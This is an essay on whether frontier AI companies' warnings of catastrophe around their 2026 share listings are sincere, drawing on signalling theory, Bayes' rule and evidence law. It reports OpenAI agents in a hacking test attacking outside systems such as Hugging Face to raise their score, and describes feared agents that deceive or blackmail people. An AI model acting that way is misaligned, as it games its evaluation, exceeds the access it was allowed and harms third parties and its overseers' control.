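# Do AI Companies' Warnings Show That They Should Slow Down? Sincerity, Competition and Stock-Market Listings

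## What AI companies said about the danger while preparing to sell shares

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have continued to develop them while warning for years that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Some of their leaders have said it could cause human extinction. In 2026, two of these companies sold shares to the public for the first time, and a third prepared to. Investors, politicians and AI researchers now disagree about whether the warnings mean that the companies should slow down, and they mostly cite the same few events.

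### The companies, the fears and the share sales

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. The four involved in these events are all American: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind; and SpaceX, the rocket company that owns Elon Musk's AI firm xAI (now SpaceXAI).

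The companies' leaders have described several dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), named loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. His most concrete fear was that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote of agents that pursue their own objectives and bargain with, trick or blackmail people to achieve them. He also wrote of engineered pathogens, and of a world where a few people with a large computer hold extreme power.

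A stated fear is a public statement by a developer or its leaders that AI could cause catastrophe or human extinction. It can be about something the world would recover from, such as a ruined internet, or about extinction, which would be permanent. How drastic a response it would justify depends a good deal on which.

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. In the United States, the company must first file a disclosure document, the prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets. The prospectus, filed on Form S-1, covers the business, its finances and its "risk factors", the things that could harm the company or its shareholders. A company can send the SEC a confidential draft first and publish the document later, as Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to do.

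### Before the filings

The best-known warning is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In March 2023, Musk had signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months, and in July he announced xAI.

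Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was close to a listing in 2023, though both already depended on private investors' money. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei dated his work on AI risk to 2016, before Anthropic existed. The fears are therefore older than the share sales and weren't made up for the IPO, but a coming IPO may still have affected when and how strongly the companies voiced them.

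Amodei did not want a slowdown in 2023. In September 2026, he wrote that the idea had made little sense then because models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, and researchers would have learned little from studying them in the extra time. He thought the models of 2026 were different.

### June and July 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The company had not yet set a price or number of shares, and said the filing gave it the option to go public after the SEC finished its review.

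Three days later Anthropic published a paper, "When AI builds itself", by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported its main figures: Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and the company's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Favaro and Clark thought this was leading towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human input, but said that nobody had achieved it yet. They also favoured a pause in development, provided that well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped on the same terms. The headline on Nolan's article omitted this condition and described Anthropic as urging "a global pause".

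When the paper appeared, Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI laboratory, at $965 billion. Nolan reported that some observers wondered whether the paper was meant to stir up excitement before the share sale.

OpenAI published two posts on 8 June. The shorter one, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (OpenAI, 2026), said that the company had filed, that it expected the news to leak, and that it had not decided on timing, partly because some of what it wanted to do would be easier as a private company. The longer one, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects. One of its purposes would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed".

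The same post listed an automated AI researcher as OpenAI's first goal and gave March 2028 as the date by which AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research. Altman and Pachocki saw no conflict between this goal and their warning, because they considered alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, a hard research problem and expected to need AI's help to solve it. A skeptic could point out that this reasoning supports building the technology they warned about. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, added that both companies had released their most powerful models yet in the same two weeks as the warnings and the filings.

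In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents taking a test of hacking skill attacked systems outside the test to raise their score. The targets included Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Altman said that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. In a podcast interview quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. By the end of the month, more than 1,200 people working at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to help build a plan for slowing down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

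### September 2026

On 6 September Pachocki published the essay asking for "extreme caution". He believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling (training ever more capable models with more computing power) at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also wrote that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling "as needed", but did not say how it would decide when that was necessary.

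Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his shares in the company would have started to vest. By then his post had more than 115 million views.

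Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on Saturday 12 September. He wrote that two things had changed his mind: the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, which he thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. He proposed "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He stated that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", though some press coverage called it a pause.

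The plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help to overcome legal obstacles. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators straight away, whatever its rivals did. He made no such commitment to limit the rate of progress, which would wait for action by other companies and governments.

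*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" within an hour, which surprised people in the industry. Berkowitz noted that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, though he had signed the 2023 letter. At half past twelve Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". In the evening Hassabis, who now chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said that the details needed working through. Altman also said that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators and need not wait for legislation before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). All three men endorsed a direction, but as Berkowitz pointed out, the companies had yet to show that they agreed on what "slow" meant.

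Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump administration official with a large following in Silicon Valley, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that the regulated firms shaped to serve themselves. Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that share prices around the world dipped on the Monday as investors considered what an AI slowdown would do to the economy.

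### The listings

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, with its own account of the dangers among the risk factors. The talk about catastrophe since June did not stop investors from buying the shares, which began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company sold them at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest IPO in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June. At the day's peak of $114.99 a share, Anthropic was worth more than $2 trillion. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97, 17 per cent above the offer price. American share indexes fell to seven-month lows the same day.

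In his second essay, published in late November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Anthropic had by then begun working with embedded evaluators.

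OpenAI has not listed. On 12 September Altman said that it would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This roughly matches what OpenAI wrote in June about things being easier as a private company. But reports of a possible delay came before Altman's explanation. In late June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company was considering waiting until 2027 because Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reported that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027, or sooner if growth held up. Either concern about safety or a wait for a better price would explain the postponement.

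At the start of December, OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was also seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Both figures were lower than in September because investors had shown less interest than the company hoped.

The four companies were therefore at different stages of going public when their leaders spoke in favor of pacing. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had traded publicly for two decades, SpaceX had been on the market for three months, Anthropic was about to file its prospectus, and OpenAI was delaying its listing. The prospect of an IPO probably doesn't fully explain the warnings, since Hassabis and Musk gave the same one when their companies were already public, though they may have had other commercial reasons.

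### What people are disagreeing about

Arguments over these events tend to run together questions that call for different evidence.

Whether the speakers are sincere is a separate question from whether they stand to gain, since both can be true. Olson quoted Gavin Baker, a technology investor who does not want a few people in control of machine intelligence, as saying that Amodei was surely sincere and that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term".

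Sincere people are often wrong, and a company could exaggerate a real danger for money, so the companies' sincerity doesn't settle whether they are right. Pachocki makes a claim about the state of a science when he writes that nobody has solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed. His honesty is one reason to take that claim seriously, and researchers outside OpenAI can look for others. The Hugging Face break-in happened regardless of whether anybody at OpenAI means what they write.

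Someone could accept the warnings about extinction and still think that a company shouldn't slow down alone, because that would only give a less careful rival the lead. Amodei argues similarly that democracies can slow down by no more than the lead that American companies hold over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. Sacks, in his dare, assumes that a company that believed its own warning would slow down alone. Without that assumption, a company's failure to do so doesn't show that it never believed the warning.

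## How a warning counts as evidence of what the speaker believes

One way to judge whether somebody means a warning is to ask how often people who don't believe it would give it anyway. This is more useful than the common approach of looking at what the speaker gains, because a sincere speaker can gain too. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much the frequency of insincere warnings affects a warning's strength as evidence.

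### Bayes' rule

Suppose that the leader of an AI company either believes that AI poses a serious danger or doesn't. The odds of belief are the probability that the leader believes it divided by the probability that the leader doesn't, so 50 per cent is odds of 1 to 1 and 80 per cent is odds of 4 to 1. When the leader gives a warning, the odds change like this:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

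The likelihood ratio of a warning is *p*/*q*, where *p* is the probability that a leader who believes in the danger would give the warning and *q* is the probability that a leader who doesn't believe in it would give the same warning.

Economists who study communication use the same rule. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the standard model, in which a sender knows something about themselves (their "type") and a receiver sees only the message. To find the probability of a type given the message, the receiver multiplies the prior probability of that type by the probability that such a sender would send the message, then divides by the sum of those products over all types. With two types, dividing one type's probability by the other's cancels the sum and leaves the odds form.

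These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose the odds are even that a leader believes there is serious danger, and that a believer would warn with probability 0.8, since some believers keep quiet. If warning helps the company, perhaps by making its product sound powerful, a non-believer might warn with probability 0.4. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so a warning raises the odds that the leader is a believer to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent. If warning hurts the company, a non-believer would rarely do it, say with probability 0.05. The ratio is then 16, so a warning raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent.

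| Probability that a non-believer warns | Likelihood ratio | Probability of belief after a warning, starting from 50% | The same, starting from 10% | Probability of belief after silence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 67% | 18% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 16 | 94% | 64% | 17% |

So a motive to warn weakens the evidence without eliminating it. A warning provides no evidence of belief only if non-believers would warn just as often as believers. The starting odds also matter. A listener who initially sees a 10 per cent chance that a leader is sincere will still think the leader is probably insincere after a warning that benefits the leader, but not after one that harms the leader. Conduct counts as evidence in the same way, so a company's decision to keep building could lower the odds again.

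Repeated warnings from the same leader aren't independent, so their ratios can't simply be multiplied together. Ten independent warnings, each with a ratio of 2, would give odds of more than 1,000 to 1. But if 40 per cent of non-believers have decided that warning benefits them, they will keep doing it, and the tenth essay adds almost no evidence to the first. A warning from a time when the speaker had different incentives is more informative, which is why it matters that Amodei dates his work on AI risk to 2016.

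Most of the argument about the companies' motives is about how likely someone would be to give a warning they didn't believe. In June, Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, told the news agency AFP that the companies' talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing" meant to calm a public backlash (The Star, *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, 2026). Sacks has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would sideline its competitors. An opinion essay in Undark argues that "Doomsaying is great marketing" because a technology able to end human existence must be important. Each of these critics offers a different reason why someone might warn of a danger they didn't believe in.

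In September, after Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the odds of extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took the post as either a disastrous gaffe or calculated fear marketing. If it was a gaffe, an employee who didn't believe the warning would have been unlikely to post it, so the post is strong evidence that Hubinger meant it. If it was marketing, such an employee would have been likely to post it too, so it is weak evidence. It is fairly hard to see how saying that Anthropic had no plan would sell shares, which favors the first reading.

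### How much cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without any direct loss, whether it is true or false. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that listeners can still have reason to believe it, because they act on what they hear, and a speaker who misleads them may suffer from their mistake. Some economists infer that nobody should believe cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin call a verbal confusion.

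In their example, a company called Rayco must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Only Sally knows how able she is. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she would claim high ability either way, so the claim is no evidence of her ability and its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1.

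Companies and the public probably fall between these cases. They share an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but they may disagree about how alarmed the public should be. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the classic model of this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission*. The sender knows a quantity that the receiver doesn't, and the receiver acts on the sender's message. Both want a stronger response when the quantity is higher, but the sender always wants a somewhat stronger response than the receiver does.

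Suppose the danger from AI lies on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The public wants regulation exactly as strict as the danger, and the company wants it stricter by 0.1. Each side considers regulation that is too strict by some amount as bad as regulation that is too lax by the same amount. If the company could name a precise figure, it would add 0.1 to the true one. The public would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would then add 0.2, and no precise figure would be believable.

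A vague message can be credible even when the company has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the company says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. On hearing "low", the public assumes the average of that range and regulates at 0.15. On hearing "high", it regulates at 0.65. A company that knows the danger is 0.2 would like regulation at 0.3. It could exaggerate only by saying "high", which would lead to regulation at 0.65. That is much further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so the company tells the truth. It is indifferent between the two messages only when the danger is exactly 0.3.

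If the company's bias rises to 0.25 or more, it would say "high" whatever it knew, and the public would learn nothing. If the bias is only 0.01, the company can credibly use as many as seven grades of danger. In general, talk conveys more when the two sides' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem was right.

For AI, this is a reason to treat the executives' percentages as rough indications of their concern. Axios reported that Amodei had given a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly" and that Musk had put the risk of extinction as high as 20 per cent. Even a listener who suspects both of moderate exaggeration can learn that they consider the danger serious, but should put little weight on the difference between 20 and 25. The AI researcher David Krueger made a similar distinction in testimony to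 Canada's Parliament, recorded on openparliament.ca. He called it "demonstrably false" that worry about extinction is a corporate stunt, but acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to hype a product.

However, the model assumes that the listener knows the direction and size of the speaker's bias, which fits the AI case badly. People disagree about whether AI companies want the public to be more frightened or less. Sacks thinks Anthropic wants strict rules, but a company that sells chatbots to schools and hospitals also has customers to reassure. The same essay reaches investors, customers, regulators and potential employees, and the company may want each of them to respond differently.

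Farrell and Rabin also point out that it can always be rational to ignore cheap talk completely. If listeners treat every statement as noise, speakers have no reason to tell the truth, so the listeners turn out to be right. Farrell and Rabin don't think people who share a language behave this way. In their view, listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

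Experiments suggest that people are also more honest than the theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory tests of the 1982 model. As predicted, senders conveyed less information when their interests diverged from the receivers'. But their messages were consistently more informative than they would have been if everyone had lied whenever it was in their interest. This is a reason to put the probability that a non-believer would warn somewhat below what self-interest alone implies. It isn't a very strong reason, because a student in a laboratory is under much less pressure than a company about to sell tens of billions of dollars of shares.

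The analysis changes when the listener can check what the speaker says. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models in which people can lie without penalty with models in which they can withhold information but can't lie about it. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove by playing that she is at least this good but can't prove that she is no better, since she might be holding back. Similarly, an AI company can demonstrate that its model is able to break into computer systems, but it can't as easily demonstrate that the model has no worse ability that nobody has found. Where proof is possible, listeners eventually assume the worst about anyone who stays silent, because the sender with the best news reveals it, the sender with the next best news then has reason to do the same, and so on.

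This works for facts about a model, but a leader can't show a private belief in the same way. Listeners therefore look for actions that only someone who held that belief would take.

### Why a signal has to cost the insincere more

A costly signal is an act that would not be worth imitating for someone who lacked the claimed belief. The idea comes from Michael Spence, who asked in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) why employers pay educated workers more even when their education taught them nothing useful for the job.

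In his example, less able workers produce 1 unit of value for an employer and able workers produce 2. The employer can't tell them apart when hiring, so it offers a wage of 2 to anyone with a certain amount of education, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else. Getting that education costs less able workers *y*\*, but able workers find it easier, so it costs them only *y*\*/2. Less able workers will skip it if 2 − *y*\* is less than 1, and able workers will get it if 2 − *y*\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y*\* is between 1 and 2. If *y*\* is 1.5, an able worker who gets the education ends up with 1.25 after subtracting its cost, and a less able worker would end up with 0.5, compared with the 1 that either would earn without it. The employer can then tell the two groups apart perfectly by their education, even though education makes nobody more productive in this example.

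This works because education costs some people more than others. Spence calls this the critical assumption: if education were equally expensive for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), a paper on how AI could make cooperation harder by making thinking easier, gives the condition in general terms: signalling requires "behaviors that incur real net costs when faked". The costs must be net because even an enormous sacrifice can be worth making for someone who is faking, if it brings them a larger gain.

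Suppose a company loses $1 billion in sales by delaying a model, but being thought sincere is worth $0.6 billion to it in trust from customers and regulators (these figures are invented). A leader who believes in the danger also values the extra safety at $0.7 billion. The believer comes out $0.3 billion ahead by delaying and a non-believer loses $0.4 billion, so only the believer would delay, and the delay is evidence of belief. If a coming share sale raised the value of a reputation for sincerity to $1.5 billion, both would delay, and the delay would not be evidence of belief even though the company still lost $1 billion in sales.

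This is one way an IPO could change how strongly a given sacrifice shows that a company believes its warning, even if the IPO changed nobody's mind. An IPO could also make the evidence stronger, if investors punish companies that slow down and the sacrifice becomes larger than an insincere company would accept.

Spence noted that reputation can partly substitute for a costly signal. People who return to a market repeatedly have a reason to be accurate, because others will remember if they weren't. AI companies do speak repeatedly, but false alarms about extinction are hard to detect. If humanity is still alive in ten years, a company that exaggerated can say that the danger was real and that precautions or luck averted it.

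### Statements against interest

American courts apply a related test to words. They generally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it says, partly because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. They make an exception for a statement against interest, which is more credible because it harms the speaker. Under the federal version in the amended *Federal Rules of Evidence*, it must be a statement that a reasonable person "would have made only if the person believed it to be true", because at the time it went so strongly against their financial interests, damaged a legal claim of theirs or exposed them to liability.

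The committee that drafted the rule explained in a note that people seldom say things that damage themselves unless they have good reason to think them true. Justice Anthony Kennedy quoted the note in a separate opinion in *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a Supreme Court case about the exception. A self-damaging statement corresponds to the case in the worked example where a non-believer warns with a probability of 0.05. According to a report from New Jersey Courts, the drafters of that state's rule thought such statements so reliable that it didn't matter whether the speaker was available to testify. The federal drafters were more careful, and their rule also requires corroborating circumstances when a party in a criminal case offers a statement that exposes its speaker to criminal liability.

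In *Williamson*, a man whom police had caught with cocaine in his car admitted his own part and said that the drugs belonged to Williamson. The Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against interest covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker. The parts that shift blame to someone else don't become credible because they accompany an admission. Company warnings are often mixed in the same way. A company might hurt itself by saying that AI could escape human control, but help itself by saying in the same paper that its AI now writes most of its code, or that careful companies should stay in the lead. Accepting the warning as sincere gives no extra reason to believe the claims that help the company.

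It is harder to tell whether the warning is against the speaker's interest at all. Confessing to drug trafficking plainly harms the person who confesses, but a chief executive who calls AI dangerous weeks before a record share sale may not be harmed by saying so. Under the legal test, someone defending the executives' sincerity would have to show that the warning harmed their interests when they gave it and that they could see this. A fall in the share price a year later, for a reason nobody foresaw, wouldn't count.

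### Attempts to apply the theory to AI

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied signalling theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a policy brief from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. Earlier that year, *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) had proposed studying announcements in AI development by the role they play in the industry, rather than by their literal meaning alone. The CSET brief went further into particular mechanisms. It used four that Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, had described for international politics:

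- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be expensive to break, such as a promise to test AI models.
- Sunk costs are ones the sender accepts from the start, such as a large investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs continue into the future, such as the cost of keeping up verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs fall due up front but the sender can earn them back, as with investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

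Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied these categories in case studies of military AI, governments' promises about democratic AI, and companies' releases of large language models. In the last case study, they noted that Anthropic held back its first Claude model until a rival had released a similar one, and they classified that decision as an installment cost.

They define a costly signal differently from Spence, as a statement or action that makes the sender lose something if they back down or fail to make good on a promise or threat. This is a good test of intentions, but it applies only when a company says what it will do, because a warning on its own contains no promise. The promise also has to be definite. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling "as needed", which left outsiders no way to tell if the company broke its word. Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators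 straight away, which people could check within weeks.

CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments or from firms in other countries, and that some signals are unintentional. Both make it harder for an outsider to estimate what a company would do if it didn't believe its own warning. A journalist may think a delay would be ruinous when the company's finance chief expects it to cost little, especially if the model wasn't ready.

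*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the theory to how the United States could convince rival countries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two difficulties that AI makes worse. One is that the stakes may grow so much that sacrifices made today no longer show what a government intends. A government that wanted to dominate others could make large sacrifices now to look restrained, then break its word once it had the technology. Something similar could apply to a company. If its leaders expect AI to produce more wealth than any industry in history, giving up a few billion dollars to win trust might be a good investment whether or not they fear the technology.

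The other difficulty is that the sender may change. The standard models assume that a sender's type stays fixed, but governments replace their officials, and officials change their minds. A signal that was honest when a government sent it can therefore be a poor guide to what that government does later. Companies have the same problem, and the first step in dealing with it is to decide whose belief a company's warning expresses.

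### Whose belief it is

The worked example is about one leader, but a company's warnings come from many people, and each of them needs a separate estimate. A chief executive writes an essay, a researcher posts on X, and lawyers help draft the risk factors in a prospectus. Lawyers have reason to list every danger that shareholders might later sue over, so they would be almost as likely to include a warning if nobody believed it. A researcher has less to gain from a warning that embarrasses their employer. The researcher may also own shares, and may care more about colleagues' respect than about the employer's approval or the value of the shares.

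Hubinger wrote "we", but his post is mainly evidence of what Hubinger himself believes. It is weaker evidence about Amodei. A chief executive who thought the danger was nonsense would be less likely to put someone with Hubinger's views in charge of alignment research, though a cynical one might hire sincere people because they are convincing. Likewise, if a finance chief thinks the extinction talk is silly, that doesn't mean the chief scientist is pretending.

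The worked example also leaves out that belief comes in degrees. Axios noted that within an AI lab, a 10 per cent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas almost nobody would accept a 10 per cent risk of disaster from a plane. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent and someone who put it at 50 per cent could both sincerely sign a statement that reducing it should be a global priority. A listener who concludes that a leader is sincere therefore still has to find out roughly how high the leader thinks the risk is.

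### Beliefs that interest has shaped

People can easily talk themselves into believing what they say, a possibility we miss if we call them either sincere or liars. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda argued in a 1990 review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, that people who want to reach a conclusion search for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they find one. Because the search feels like honest thinking, they don't notice how much they were guided by what they wanted to believe.

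In an experiment that Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein described in 1997, pairs of people read the same file on a real lawsuit over a road accident, then tried to negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. They also guessed what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. People playing the plaintiff guessed higher than those playing the defendant. When participants knew their roles before reading the file, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent when they learned their roles afterwards. Knowing their side while they read seems to have changed what they took from the evidence, and the bonus didn't prevent this.

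William von Hippel and Robert Trivers proposed in 2011 that self-deception may have evolved because it helps people to deceive others. A person who believes a falsehood shows none of the signs of lying. Whether or not that account of evolution is right, a self-deceived leader would pass every test of sincerity, because these tests can show that a leader holds a belief but not how the leader came to hold it. Such a leader would warn in private as well as in public and might give up a good deal of money, just as an unbiased believer would.

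Self-interest could push people who build AI in either direction. They have a reason to think the technology is immensely powerful, since that makes their work important and their shares valuable. They also have a reason to think they are the right people to handle it, since otherwise they might have to stop. A person can easily hold both beliefs, but the first would make warnings more alarming, while the second would make slowing down seem less urgent. An experiment about a road accident can't show which effect is stronger inside an AI laboratory.

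*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a warning that experts may use their intelligence to dismiss evidence against their own views. The essay doesn't accuse any particular researcher of this. It recommends judging the argument instead of the person making it, and adds that deferring to experts works less well when uncertainty is high.

### A sincere belief can still be false

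An honest, unbiased person can still be wrong. The drafters' notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013) list perception, memory and narration as the factors in evaluating a witness, and an honest witness may have seen, remembered or described something badly. To get from a leader's belief to the truth about AI, we therefore need a second likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the leader would be to believe in the danger if it were real than if it weren't. We can't work out that ratio from the probability that the leader is sincere, even if that probability is 94 per cent.

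The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and its website responds to people who dismiss the danger as hype. *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on that website, says that no amount of arguing about executives' schemes can reveal whether AI research is on track to kill people. The same reasoning applies equally to readers who treat the executives' fear as proof of the danger.

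How much an honest speaker's word adds as evidence depends on what the speaker could know. An OpenAI engineer who reports that the company's agents attacked Hugging Face is describing an event that left records on other people's computers. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is a forecast of something that has never happened, and a listener can be certain that he means it without knowing whether he can forecast it well.

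## The argument that a believer would stop

Many people think the companies' conduct shows what their leaders really believe. Two days after Amodei's September essay on pacing, *The Big Whine*, by the economist Dean Baker (2026), asked readers to imagine a fertilizer company that learns its product is a carcinogen and could kill millions of people. Baker wrote that the company should warn customers who already have some in stock, but should also shut down. If it issued the warning and kept producing fertilizer by the truckload, people would think that "something here doesn't add up". Musk, Altman and Amodei, in Baker's view, could also shut down their companies if they really feared a catastrophe.

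The thought is older than the share sales. When AI leaders signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, a writer at PC Gamer, in *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*, wondered why they didn't "you know, just stop?" Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Someone who believed that their product might kill everyone would stop making it if they could.
2. The leaders of AI companies could stop making theirs.
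3. They haven't stopped.
4. So they don't believe that their product might kill everyone.

Nobody disputes that the companies are still building. A chief executive would need the board's agreement, but a company can close or stop training more capable models. That leaves the first premise, that a believer would stop. This is a claim about how people behave when they hold a frightening belief.

People can believe their product is deadly and keep making it, so the argument can claim only that a believer would *probably* stop. In 2006 a US federal judge found that the big cigarette companies had known for decades that smoking causes cancer, and had denied it in public while they went on selling cigarettes. The AI companies' behavior looks so odd because they announce their fears, whereas the cigarette companies hid what they knew.

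Baker's comparison with a fertilizer company makes this argument seem more obvious than it is. The fertilizer company has discovered that its product causes cancer, and farmers can buy another brand. An AI leader has a forecast that might be wrong, about a technology that might also do a lot of good. Baker accepts that AI could conceivably cause human extinction, though he thinks a nuclear war started by Donald Trump is far more likely. He suspects that if the executives fear anything, it is a smaller disaster, such as an AI system destroying a bank's records, which would lead to lawsuits that bankrupt the company responsible.

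### Faking, recklessness or ambition

Critics who agree that the companies are warning and building at the same time draw three different conclusions from it.

Some conclude that the companies are pretending to be afraid. In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, the philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026) describes the warnings as a scare tactic that could help established companies keep out new competitors.

Others conclude that the fear is real and the conduct is reckless. Coxon, for example, charges that the companies are gambling with people's lives. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, accuses AI companies of acting with "disregard for the safety of the general public". The principle behind the charge is stated in the title of an article in the political magazine Current Affairs, *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity,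 It Shouldn’t Exist*. Because it concerns what a believer *should* do, critics can use it to condemn the companies without accusing anybody of lying. According to *If you don’t think AI can wipe out humanity, you must read* (Obeidallah, 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of three AI companies in August, "Stop building machines that humans cannot control". He based this demand on reports that the companies were already losing control, not on what their executives believed.

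The remaining view is that the fear is real but matters less than ambition. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he "is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic published its prospectus less than six weeks later. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Appears to Be the First Company to Go Public by Warning*, thought that no company had previously approached the stock market by arguing that its own existence could bring about humanity's downfall.

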